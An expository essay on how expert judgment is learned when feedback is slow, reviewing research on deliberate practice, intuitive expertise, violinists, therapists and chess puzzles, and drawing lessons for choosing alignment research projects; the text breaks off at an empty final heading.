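# Training expert judgment when feedback is slow, and what it suggests for alignment research

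## Why is judgment hard to learn when feedback is slow?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Suppose an alignment researcher has time for one of two projects, each about six months long. One would look for traces of deception in a language model's internal activity. The other would test whether models behave differently when nobody appears to be watching. Both look reasonable, and colleagues disagree about which is better. Six months after choosing, the researcher may have a paper, a negative result, or code that never quite worked, and it may take years more to find out whether the work made AI systems safer.

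A choice like this calls for judgment, which means choosing or estimating well when no rule or calculation settles the answer. Alignment researchers tend to speak of "research taste", meaning judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what results mean. Physicians, military commanders and intelligence analysts need judgment too, and they also often wait a long time to learn how their decisions turned out, if they learn at all. Teachers in those fields have tried to train it with simulated patients, war games and forecasting tournaments. Psychologists have studied the difficulty of acquiring it for decades.

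### Practice with and without a teacher

The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson spent much of his career asking what kind of practice produces experts. The term that he and two colleagues introduced in 1993, deliberate practice, is narrower than its popular use suggests. It means effortful practice on tasks designed to improve a specific part of performance, with feedback and repetition, usually under a teacher who knows how the skill is built. Ericsson (2020), in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, lists five criteria:

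- The task has a clear goal, which the learner fully understands.
- The learner can perform the task alone.
- Feedback comes at once, and the learner can act on it.
- The learner can repeat the same task or a similar one.
- A teacher designs the task for that individual and guides the work.

The model case is a student at a music academy, who sees a teacher for about an hour a week and works alone in between. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes how the student holds the intended sound in mind, plays, hears where the attempt falls short, and tries again. At the next lesson the teacher checks the result and sets a new goal. Music teachers have had centuries to find out which exercises work.

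Purposeful practice meets the first four criteria but lacks the teacher. It is focused and has goals and feedback, but no established method of teaching the skill, as when someone studies chess positions alone. Ericsson and Harwell use "naive practice" for simply doing the job as it comes. Researchers dispute how much any of these kinds of practice improves performance, but someone who picks a research project every six months and hopes to get better at picking is clearly engaged in naive practice, because they get no immediate feedback, cannot repeat the choice, and have no teacher with a proven method.

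Practice could meet all the criteria and still not improve judgment. Ericsson gives the example of a motivated Tarot student who has an experienced teacher and does the assigned practice, but is very unlikely to get better at predicting clients' futures.

### A valid environment and a chance to learn it

The Tarot student has nothing to learn from the cards. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein generalized this point in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions fast, usually without comparing options. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer.

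Learning expert judgment therefore depends on two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning that the cues a person can see reliably predict the outcomes that matter. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, which takes prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could detect a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers identified the cues, several of them new to the medical literature, by asking the nurses about particular incidents. Other people later used this work to build a training programme for new nurses. A trader who guesses at share prices has no such cues to find, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

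Learning good judgment requires both a regular environment and a chance to learn its patterns, and either can be missing without the other. A veteran firefighter may face a skyscraper fire in which the steel's heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. The physics is regular, but the firefighter has never had a chance to learn it. A day trader gets results every evening, but there is almost nothing to learn from them. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) also treats feedback quality and task predictability as separate limits on expertise.

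| Task | Do visible cues predict the result? | When and how does the result arrive? | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Well | Within a day, clearly | Daily practice and a record of forecasts |
| Diagnosis in an emergency room | Fairly well | Late, and for only some patients | Follow-up, past cases, simulated patients |
| Picking shares that will beat the market | Hardly at all | Quickly | A different task, such as valuing the company |
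| Forecasting politics many years ahead | Hardly at all, in Kahneman and Klein's view | Years later, often ambiguously | Nearer questions, if cues predict those better |

If the cues are good and results are merely late, the remedy is to show learners more results sooner. If the cues are poor, faster results will mostly teach superstitions, and there are two other options. One is to use a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction was more accurate than human judges in 63, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. They attribute the advantage to consistency and to the ability of statistics to detect cues too weak for a person to notice. But a formula needs a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of success, and a researcher choosing between two novel projects has neither. The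 other option is to ask a different question, one with better cues. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can be expert at valuing a company and still have no ability to predict changes in its share price.

Nobody knows how valid the environment of alignment research is, and it may take a long time to find out. Kahneman and Klein recall that the outcome was not obvious when Philip Tetlock began his study of long-term political forecasts, and that about fifteen years passed before it was clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Parts of the researcher's choice look learnable, such as whether the planned experiment could distinguish between two explanations, or whether a small model will show the effect at all. Predicting whether a technique will matter for AI systems that do not exist yet looks much more like long-range political forecasting. So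 the researcher may well face both problems, in different proportions for different parts of the same decision.

Delayed feedback can impair learning even when the cues are reliable. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), students sorted rectangles of green dots into two categories over 600 trials. Some heard after each trial whether they were right, while others heard the results only after every six trials, as a run of tones. When the category depended only on the rectangle's size, both groups ended with about the same accuracy (85% with immediate feedback, 84% with deferred). When students had to combine size with the density of the dots, accuracy over the last 100 trials was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with deferred. The real gap was probably wider, because the analysis excluded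 students who never did clearly better than chance, and on this task that removed eight from the deferred group and two from the immediate group.

The delay here was only seconds, so we can infer little from the figures about projects that last months. The design is still suggestive, because students couldn't tell which of their answers were right. They heard the tones for correct answers first and then the tones for errors, so they knew only how many they had got right. Someone who finishes a project is in much the same position, because they get one verdict on many decisions.

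### Seeing only the option one chose

Even a prompt and accurate verdict would cover only the project that the researcher carried out. The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth described in 1978 how such partial feedback affects learning, and summarised the argument in a review (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981). An employer sees how the people they hired perform, but never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants would do the job well. An employer who chooses at random will be happy with about four in five hires, and may credit their own judgment. To find out whether interviews improve the selection, the employer would need the success rate among rejected applicants, which nobody has.

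Acting on a judgment can also produce the result that seems to confirm it. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and who gives those customers better service. They tip well, which strengthens his belief. He could test it by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his judgment is good, the experiment will cost him money. The formal model in the 1978 paper combined such effects with the share of options chosen and the underlying rate of success. In the model, people could become and remain confident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

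Selection in elite sport follows the same pattern. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes how chosen athletes receive coaching, funding and support, while those left out often lose the conditions they need to produce comparable evidence. Similarly, a chosen research project gets six months of its author's best hours, while a rejected one gets nothing unless another group takes it up.

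Researchers also cannot rely on feeling confident as a sign that their judgment is good. As a psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein add that professionals often get ample feedback on short-term tasks while their feedback on long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and that this combination breeds overconfidence. Alignment researchers seem prone to this. They find out quickly whether their code runs and whether a small experiment worked, and the confidence they gain could easily carry over to their choice of projects, where it is much less justified.

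### Speed, noise and richness

Feedback varies in speed, noise and richness. Speed is how soon the result follows the decision. Noise is how far the result misrepresents the quality of the decision. Richness is how much the learner can find out from the result about what to change.

A tennis player who tries a drop shot sees within a second or two whether it worked and that the ball fell a foot short. An emergency physician may hear only weeks later that a patient recovered. By then, other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behaviour have also affected the result, making it hard to tell how much the physician's decisions helped. Larrick and Feiler describe a shop manager who learns exactly what demand was in months when stock is left over, but only that demand was higher than the order in months when everything sells. Over time, such managers come to underestimate demand.

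By these measures, a six-month project provides bad feedback for learning judgment. The feedback is slow, and it is noisy because a software bug or a departing collaborator can make a good idea fail, while a lucky finding can make a bad one succeed. If the only feedback is a conference's acceptance or rejection, it also contains little information.

Process feedback, which compares a person's reasoning with a standard such as an expert's reasoning, can be richer and quicker than outcome feedback, which shows what happened after a judgment. Psychologists who study how people learn to predict from cues draw a similar distinction. A Brunswik Society bibliography of that work (2022) contrasts outcome feedback, which may follow each trial, with "cognitive feedback", which concerns the person's own thinking and the structure of the task. A mentor can give process feedback on a project plan the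 same afternoon, before luck can affect the result.

People find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. Decision theorists have long argued for judging decisions by how people make them. Einhorn and Hogarth see merit in this, but they observe that outcomes are visible and often unambiguous, while evaluating a process is complicated. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, a 2025 study, measured this effect in doctors who supervise general practice trainees. The supervisors read case descriptions with identical diagnostic reasoning, some ending in a correct diagnosis and some in a wrong one. When the diagnosis was wrong, they scored the reasoning a full point lower out of ten and wrote about 31% more negative comments, even though about 97% of the points in their feedback concerned process. A mentor who wants to keep the outcome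 from influencing feedback on a researcher's reasoning should therefore write that feedback before anyone knows how the project went.

### How many decisions would it take?

Suppose every decision is between two options, one of which is better, and someone can eventually say which. A researcher who picks the better option 60% of the time has real skill, which would be worth a lot over a career. How many decisions would an observer need to see to tell this researcher from someone flipping a coin?

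The usual convention is a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that a coin-flipper has a 5% chance of looking different from chance, with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the skilled researcher. The number of decisions is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. At two project choices a year, 194 decisions take 97 years. At one small experimental decision a day, they take a little over six months.

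The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. In the last row below, the researcher is still right 60% of the time, but the verdict on each decision is wrong at random one time in five, so verdict and choice agree only 56% of the time.

| Share of decisions the researcher gets right | Decisions needed | At two a year | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 24 years | under 7 weeks |
| 60% | 194 | 97 years | a little over 6 months |
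| 55% | 783 | about 390 years | just over 2 years |
| 60%, with one verdict in five wrong | 543 | about 270 years | about 18 months |

Twenty researchers who pooled their records could reach 194 project choices in about five years, but those records would show only whether the group chooses well, not which members do. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that someone can tell which option was better. Often nobody can, because the rejected project was never carried out.

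A person can start learning well before the 194 decisions needed to demonstrate skill. The calculation treats each decision only as right or wrong, but a learner who also finds out why a choice was wrong learns more from each case. This is the practical argument for more detailed feedback. Still, a researcher who relies only on project outcomes will retire before seeing enough of them to demonstrate skill.

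### Substitutes for a late outcome

If the real outcome comes too late, something has to stand in for it. There are four main candidates.

The most direct way to get faster feedback is to practice on past cases with known outcomes. The trainee sees what was known at the time of an old decision, commits to a choice, and then learns what happened. Larrick and Feiler stress that nobody has to learn everything through personal trial and error; medical students, for example, start from what thousands of earlier studies have established. A trainee can work through a few dozen old cases in a week. However, the trainee may already know how the famous ones ended. The archive also has the problem Einhorn and Hogarth described, because it holds results only for the projects that people chose to do.

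A simulation produces an outcome on demand. Pilots practise engine failures in a simulator because real ones are rare and expensive, and a player who loses a war game can replay it and try the other option, which is rarely possible in real life. But the outcome comes from the designer's model of the world, so the trainee will also learn any errors in that model.

An expert key is a set of experts' answers used to score trainees when the true outcome is unknown. It can supply process feedback on almost any question within minutes. Its value depends on whether the experts worked in a valid environment and had a chance to learn its regularities. Agreement among the experts is not enough to show this, because a panel of Tarot readers might also agree with one another.

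The remaining substitute is a related question that can be answered sooner. For example, a researcher can predict the result of this week's experiment and check on Friday, rather than wait to see whether the whole line of research succeeds. Teams can reorganise their work in the same way. Neel Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering them and towards work it can check on proxy tasks. This approach provides real outcomes quickly, but it is uncertain whether the skill transfers to tasks the person did not practise. A researcher could become very good at predicting Friday's result without getting better at choosing the next project.

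## Does practice make professionals better at their work?

The case for deliberate practice began with research on violin students, who hear their mistakes immediately and can try again. Professionals can seldom do this, and researchers still disagree about how much the findings about violinists apply to them.

### The violin students of West Berlin

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin. Professors nominated students who might have careers as international soloists, and ten of them became the "best" group. The researchers chose ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained future teachers. They matched the groups by age and sex. On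 average the students were 23 and had started practising at about eight.

Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since they started. They also rated 22 activities for relevance to their playing and kept a diary for a week. Of the 30 students, 27 gave practising alone the highest relevance rating. By age 18, the best violinists had practised alone for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among experts.

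The study's design can't support a conclusion that strong. Nobody assigned these children to practise more or less. A child who improves easily may enjoy practising, attract better teachers, and therefore practise more. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed their studies to test whether more talented people practise more. In addition, all 30 students had won places at the academy, so the study included nobody who had practised for thousands of hours and made little progress.

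The hours are also recollections. When the students estimated their practice in a typical current week, they gave figures about five hours higher than their diaries showed, apparently because they reported the practice they aspired to. In the diaries, the best and the good violinists both practised about 24 hours a week, so the difference in hours between these two groups comes entirely from what they remembered of their childhood and teens.

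### A repeat with blinded interviewers

For *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (2019), Macnamara and Maitra spent four years recruiting 39 violinists, in three groups of 13, from the Cleveland Institute of Music and Case Western Reserve University to repeat the Berlin study. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups. In Berlin, the interviewers had told students the purpose of the study beforehand, which could have influenced their answers. Macnamara and Maitra also asked separately about practice that a teacher had designed. Ericsson often treated a teacher's involvement as part of the definition of deliberate practice, but the Berlin interviews had asked only about practising alone.

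| Average hours by age 18 | Berlin, alone | Cleveland, alone | Cleveland, teacher-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 | 6,251 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 | 6,821 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 | 2,799 |

The less accomplished students had again practised much less. But the best violinists had, on average, practised somewhat less than the good ones. Each group had only 13 students, so this difference is very uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the best group's advantage of about minus 5,200 to plus 2,000 hours, which only just excludes the 2,109-hour advantage found in Berlin.

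Macnamara and Maitra calculate that hours of solitary practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in Cleveland, compared with 48% in the original Berlin study. The share would be 100% if hours predicted performance perfectly and 0% if they were no help at all. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the Berlin figure comes from merging the top two groups. The test statistics published in 1993 imply about 38% when all three groups are kept separate, so the effect probably shrank by less than the drop from 48% to 26% suggests. Teacher-designed practice explained 23% in Cleveland, so it predicted skill no better than solitary practice.

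The results may have differed because the Cleveland students were more accomplished. They had successfully entered about eight competitions each, compared with about one in Berlin, and practice may distinguish people less once everyone is very good. Even so, the repeat study leaves little support for the idea that hours of practice separate future soloists from their merely good classmates.

### Pooling 88 studies

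Violinists are a small part of the literature. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. It counted as deliberate practice any structured activity created to improve performance, whether or not a teacher designed it. Macnamara and her colleagues later corrected some of the figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the newer ones.

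| Field | Participants in 2014 analysis | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 321 | under 1% | 1% |

The discouraging figure for professionals in the bottom row rests on seven results from 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. The average correlation was 0.05, and its reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.25. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the upper end would correspond to about 6%. A strong relationship across these studies is therefore unlikely, but they are weak evidence about professions in general.

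The percentages measure how much of the difference between people practice explains, not how much any one person would gain by practising. Hambrick and colleagues make this point with the example of a college student who trained for more than 200 hours to memorise strings of random digits, and went from 7 digits to 79. If a whole class did the same training and improved by the same amount, practice would explain none of the remaining differences between classmates, even though they had all improved greatly. The 2014 analysis excluded experiments that compared trained with untrained people, the studies that could show whether training works.

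People differ greatly in how much practice they need. Among 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club, those who had become masters reported practising for about 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours to reach that level. A programme that makes one researcher excellent after 3,000 hours of exercises could leave another well short of that standard.

The 2014 analysis also sorted tasks by how much the situation can change while a person is acting. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an in-flight emergency. This kind of predictability differs from the validity of an environment, which concerns whether visible cues predict outcomes. But the pattern is discouraging for research, where the situation can change a lot during a six-month project.

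The way researchers counted hours mattered too. Practice explained 20% of the variance in studies based on interviews about past practice, and 5% in studies based on logs kept at the time. Some of this gap may exist because the studies with logs covered different fields. People who became good may also remember practising more than they did.

### Does a stricter definition rescue the claim?

Ericsson replied that many of the pooled studies had not measured deliberate practice, and some of his examples are convincing. One study of nursing education counted hours spent at lectures and seminars. Another study included time athletes spent watching their sport on television. In a study of football referees, the researchers themselves had said that most of the recorded training was irrelevant to making accurate calls.

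Ericsson and Harwell reanalysed the 2014 data and kept only the results that met three criteria. The study had to measure superior performance that people could reproduce, the practice had to aim at improving that performance, and people had to practise alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 of the 157 results met all three. In these, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, about twice the corrected figure of 14% for the full set.

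Ericsson and Harwell then adjusted for measurement error. People misremember their hours and have good and bad days, and both kinds of noise weaken the observed correlation. The standard adjustment divides the variance explained by the reliability of each measure, meaning how consistent its results would be if someone measured again:

0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

Here 0.54 is the observed correlation, 0.6 is the assumed reliability of the practice estimates, and 0.8 is that of the performance measures. The correction raises the share of variance explained from 29% to 61%, which would justify saying that practice "largely" accounts for skill. But the result depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the share explained falls to 46%.

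The stricter definition partly restores support for the claim in games, music and sport, but not in the professions, because none of their seven results passed the tests. The reanalysis also doesn't show that a teacher is essential. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice guided by a coach or teacher and 0.51 for practice without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only eight results of one kind and six of the other, the reanalysis could easily have missed a real advantage for coaching.

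Hambrick and colleagues' more serious complaint is that Ericsson kept changing what counted as deliberate practice. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 pooled studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as evidence for deliberate practice. Five years later, he and Harwell counted eight results as deliberate practice, seven of them from studies he had rejected. In 2009 Ericsson cited a study of Scrabble players as evidence for activities that met the criteria, but a 2019 paper he co-wrote stated that Scrabble players cannot engage in deliberate practice because the game has no professional coaches.

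Hambrick and colleagues are parties to this dispute, but they quote the conflicting statements side by side, and the inconsistency is hard to explain away. If a researcher can decide after seeing the results whether people practised properly, no result can count against the theory. *The Problems with Deliberate Practice*, a post on the business blog Commoncog, describes the same circular reasoning in sport, where an athlete's success is credited to deliberate practice and failure is blamed on practising wrongly.

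A narrow definition need not have this problem. Researchers could fix the criteria in advance, record practice as it happens, and measure performance later. Better still, they could assign people at random to different kinds of practice. In a field without established teaching methods, though, only purposeful practice is possible under Ericsson's narrow definition. A programmer who tried to apply Ericsson's ideas to writing and management reports in the Commoncog post that the hard part was working out which sub-skills existed and in what order to learn them. Anyone designing exercises for alignment researchers would have to do that work first.

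### Years on the job

Ericsson's distinction between practice and experience has held up well, whatever one thinks of his stronger claims. At work, people have to perform now and mistakes have consequences, so they rely on methods they already trust. The 1993 paper gives the example of a baseball batter, who may face 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, with perhaps one or two testing a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter could face several hundred pitches.

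People with long experience can therefore still perform well below what they could achieve. Ericsson and colleagues cite an old study of typesetters with about ten years in the trade, whose output rose by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. Some of the increase presumably came from extra effort, but the typesetters had clearly not reached their limit in ten years of daily work. A group of older expert pianists had practised alone for about 58,000 hours, compared with about 18,000 for a younger group, yet performed no better. Ericsson and Harwell explain that much of the later practice maintained the pianists' skill, though ageing may also have cancelled out some gains.

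Doctors seem to get worse with experience, at least on the measures researchers have used. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) examined 62 studies that related physicians' knowledge or quality of care to their age or years in practice. In 32, every measure declined as experience increased, and only one study found improvement on every measure. Choudhry, the lead author, called the results "paradoxical" in the Harvard Gazette (2005), since people generally assume that clinical experience improves care.

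Differences in training may explain part of this. Many of the studies compared older and younger doctors at a single point in time, and the older ones had trained under different standards. In 15 studies, doctors with more years in practice were less likely to follow current standards for diagnostic and screening tests. But a doctor who has missed a new guideline may still be very good at recognising an unusual illness. The review is therefore strong evidence that experience does not keep doctors' knowledge up to date, but weaker evidence about their judgment in difficult cases.

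### Therapists who track their results

Psychotherapists face a problem much closer to the alignment researcher's. A therapist can see how a client reacts during a session, but may not learn for months whether the treatment helped. Clients who drop out often don't say why, and nobody learns how a client would have done with a different approach.

In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues followed 170 therapists and 6,591 of their clients, in some cases for almost 18 years. On average, the therapists' results got very slightly worse over time. Some therapists did improve, and fewer clients left treatment early as their therapists gained experience. Because the study followed the same therapists, the decline cannot simply reflect a difference between generations, as it might in the studies of doctors.

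Many clinics have tried to give therapists better feedback. Clients fill in a short questionnaire at each session, and software compares their progress with what is typical for similar clients and warns the therapist when someone is falling behind. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using Progress Feedback to Improve Outcomes*, pooled 58 studies of such systems and found a small benefit to clients, whose symptoms improved by about 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without it.

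It is less clear that therapists learn anything from the warnings. A warning can help a therapist treat the client it concerns without making the therapist any better with the next one. To show learning, a study would have to find that therapists who had used the system got better results with new clients, ideally after the warnings had stopped.

Deliberate practice is meant to supply that learning. The therapist uses the tracking data to find a weakness, then rehearses responses to recorded or acted clients while a coach gives feedback. In *Testing a Deliberate Practice Workshop* (2021), Westra, Norouzian and colleagues randomly assigned therapists to either a workshop of this kind or a conventional one. Both taught therapists how to respond when clients resist change. Those who had practised with feedback showed more skill in later tests, which included interviews with volunteers. The trial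 did not test whether the therapists' own clients recovered faster or more often.

The most encouraging evidence about client outcomes comes from an agency that combined outcome tracking with deliberate practice. *Creating a Climate for Therapist Improvement* (Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that the agency's results improved over seven years, and that individual therapists improved by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Therapists elsewhere had been getting slightly worse. But the study had no control group, and the agency changed several things at once, so the gain might have come from the tracking, the practice, or working somewhere that cared about results.

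## What do chess problem sets train, and does it carry over?

Chess is a good place to see what practice on problem sets can do, because players have trained this way for generations and tournament ratings measure their skill unusually well. Practice is also easy to get. A chess player can open an app and work through a hundred decisions, with answers, in an afternoon, while a therapist who wants to rehearse a difficult conversation needs a recording or an actor, and ideally a coach.

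### How a problem set works

A chess puzzle is a position, often from a real game, in which one side has a move or short sequence that wins or saves the game. In an easy one, Black's king stands on the back row behind three of its own pawns, and no black piece guards that row. White can checkmate by moving a rook there, because the pawns block the king's escape. In a harder version, a black rook guards the row, and White must first lure it away, perhaps by giving up the queen.

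The solver commits to a move and then checks it. A website shows the answer at once and uses the solver's result to choose the next position, so the puzzles get harder as the solver improves. Some players work through the same few hundred positions several times, trying to go faster each time.

Most solvers have no teacher to pick their exercises, so in Ericsson's terms they are doing purposeful practice. But puzzle books group positions by theme and difficulty, which is part of what a teacher would do.

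### Seeing the board in patterns

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered better moves than weaker players did, though they considered about as many and looked about as far ahead. This suggests that strong players don't win by calculating more. De Groot also showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters and grandmasters typically put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces on the right squares, while weaker players did much worse.

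In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. After looking for five seconds at a position of about 25 pieces from the middle of a real game, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

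So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remember each group as one item. If a person can hold about five groups in mind, each of four or five pieces, that accounts for more than 20 pieces. In a later test, the master recognised four of nine positions but recalled them hardly better than the other five (83% of the pieces against 79%), so he was not just relying on famous games he had memorised.

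The 1973 experiment tested only one master, and its result for random boards turned out to be slightly wrong. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest did in every experiment except the 1973 one. A gap of 400 rating points, enough for the stronger player to expect about 91% of the points in a match, went with about five more pieces recalled from a real position but only about one more from a random board.

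The chunk theory predicts a small advantage for experts, since a few familiar groups of pieces will turn up on a random board by chance. The advantage also appears outside chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled 28 samples of people including musicians and programmers. The correlation between skill and memory for scrambled material was 0.41, or 0.29 after an adjustment for studies that probably went unpublished.

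This fits Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. On that account, solving a puzzle would add a pattern and its associated move to memory, and the player would later recognise the pattern in a game. That is plausible, but the recall experiments can't confirm it, because they compare people who already differ in skill and don't test whether solving puzzles improves play.

### Do players improve by studying or by playing?

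*The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (2005) is the best-known evidence on chess practice. Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues asked two samples of tournament players, about 400 in all, how much time they had spent on different chess activities. Serious solitary study predicted skill better than tournament play or formal instruction. Grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours on it in their first decade of serious chess, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

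Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues, including Charness, reanalysed the data in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill* (2019). Players' highest ratings correlated at 0.58 with hours of solitary study and 0.43 with hours of tournament play. Study and lessons together explained about 41% of the variance in ratings, and adding tournament play raised that by only 0.6 percentage points.

Keener players may both study more and earn higher ratings, so the link between study hours and ratings doesn't show that players should study more and compete less. Keenness could also explain why the number of chess books a player owned had a correlation of 0.58 with their rating, since buying books alone does not make anyone a strong player.

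The Buenos Aires study of how long players took to become masters also gave a different answer about competition. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, surveyed 104 players and found that practice with other people, which included tournament games, predicted ratings at least as well as solitary study. Their equation was

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of group practice) + 168 if the player had ever had a coach

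According to this equation, a player with 1,000 hours of group practice would be rated 243 points higher than one with 100 hours. A player with 2,000 hours would be rated about 73 points higher than one with 1,000, and a player with 11,000 only about 10 points higher than one with 10,000. The equation is based on different players at one time, so it does not show how much any one of them would improve with another 1,000 hours. Still, competition might help, because opponents often analyse a tournament game together afterwards, and a weaker player can learn how a stronger one was thinking.

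Gobet and Campitelli could trace the route to master level for 34 players, who needed an average of 11,053 hours of solitary and group practice combined. Some others practised for more than 25,000 hours without reaching that level. Counting only solitary study, the masters needed between 728 and 16,120 hours, a 22-fold difference.

The players estimated all these hours from memory, as the violin students did. Charness and colleagues also recorded serious study as a single total, which could include puzzles, opening theory and old games. Their results support solitary chess study, but they do not show that puzzles are the part that helps.

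### Guessing the master's move

Puzzles cover only positions where a decisive move is available. To practise the rest of the game, many players take a published game between masters, cover the moves and play one side. At each turn they choose a move, ideally writing down why, before uncovering the master's. If the two differ, they try to work out what the master saw. A single game can supply 30 or 40 decisions, most of them undramatic, such as whether to exchange queens or which piece to bring into play.

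Committing to a move before seeing the master's matters because someone who just reads through the game will find most of the master's moves sensible and may never notice that they would have played something else.

Using a master's move as the answer key can mislead students, because their own move may be just as good and masters make mistakes. Chess players can now settle most of these disagreements with an engine, a program that plays far better than any human. Researchers have no comparable way to check a mentor's opinion of a research plan.

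Ericsson and Charness, in *Expert Performance*, thought that studying games alone in this way had "most of the characteristics of deliberate practice" but was probably less effective than individual study with a skilled teacher. If a teacher's lessons make study more productive, each extra hour of study should go with a larger rating gain among players who have had more lessons. Burgoyne and colleagues tested for this and found no sign of it.

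However, years of lessons are a crude measure of good teaching. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021) accounted for the quality and individualisation of practice among 178 chess players. Structured practice had more than three times the effect on skill when it was individualised and of high quality. Neither study assigned players to better or worse teaching, so neither settles whether a teacher is essential.

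### Why chess is easy to drill, and what a puzzle gives away

Much of this depends on conditions that are rare outside games. Anyone with a laptop can check a chess answer in seconds. The rules have hardly changed in centuries, so a pattern from a game played in 1890 still works. Millions of recorded games supply positions for every theme and level. Alignment researchers can check far fewer of their decisions, the AI systems they study change every few months, and few people write down the options they rejected.

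Even in chess, puzzles leave out an important part of judgment, which is recognizing when to think hard. The solver knows that a solution exists and that this is the moment to look for it. In a game, the player has to notice, with the clock running, that a position needs ten minutes of thought when the last one needed ten seconds.

An ordinary puzzle set also hides false alarms, because every position in it has a solution. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 positions in real games contain a winning trick. A well-drilled player finds 40 of them, but also believes there is a trick in 95 of the 950 positions that have none. The player is then right in 40 of 135 cases, or about 30%. On the puzzle set, the same player would score 80% and not learn about the false alarms.

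| Exercise | Who notices that the moment is important? | What checks the decision? | Rough number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle set | Whoever chose the position | A known solution, at once | Dozens an hour |
| Guessing a master's moves | The player | The master's move, then an engine | 30 or 40 a game |
| Tournament game | The player | The opponent, the result and later analysis | 30 or 40 a game |
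| Choosing a research project | The researcher | Often nothing for months or years | One or two a year |

A coach can partly fix this by mixing in positions where the best move is a quiet one, without labeling them. The equivalent skill in research is recognizing when an odd result deserves another week of work and when an exciting one is probably a bug. Exercises in which every odd result is a discovery would train researchers to pursue odd results even when they are probably bugs.

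### How far chess skill carries over

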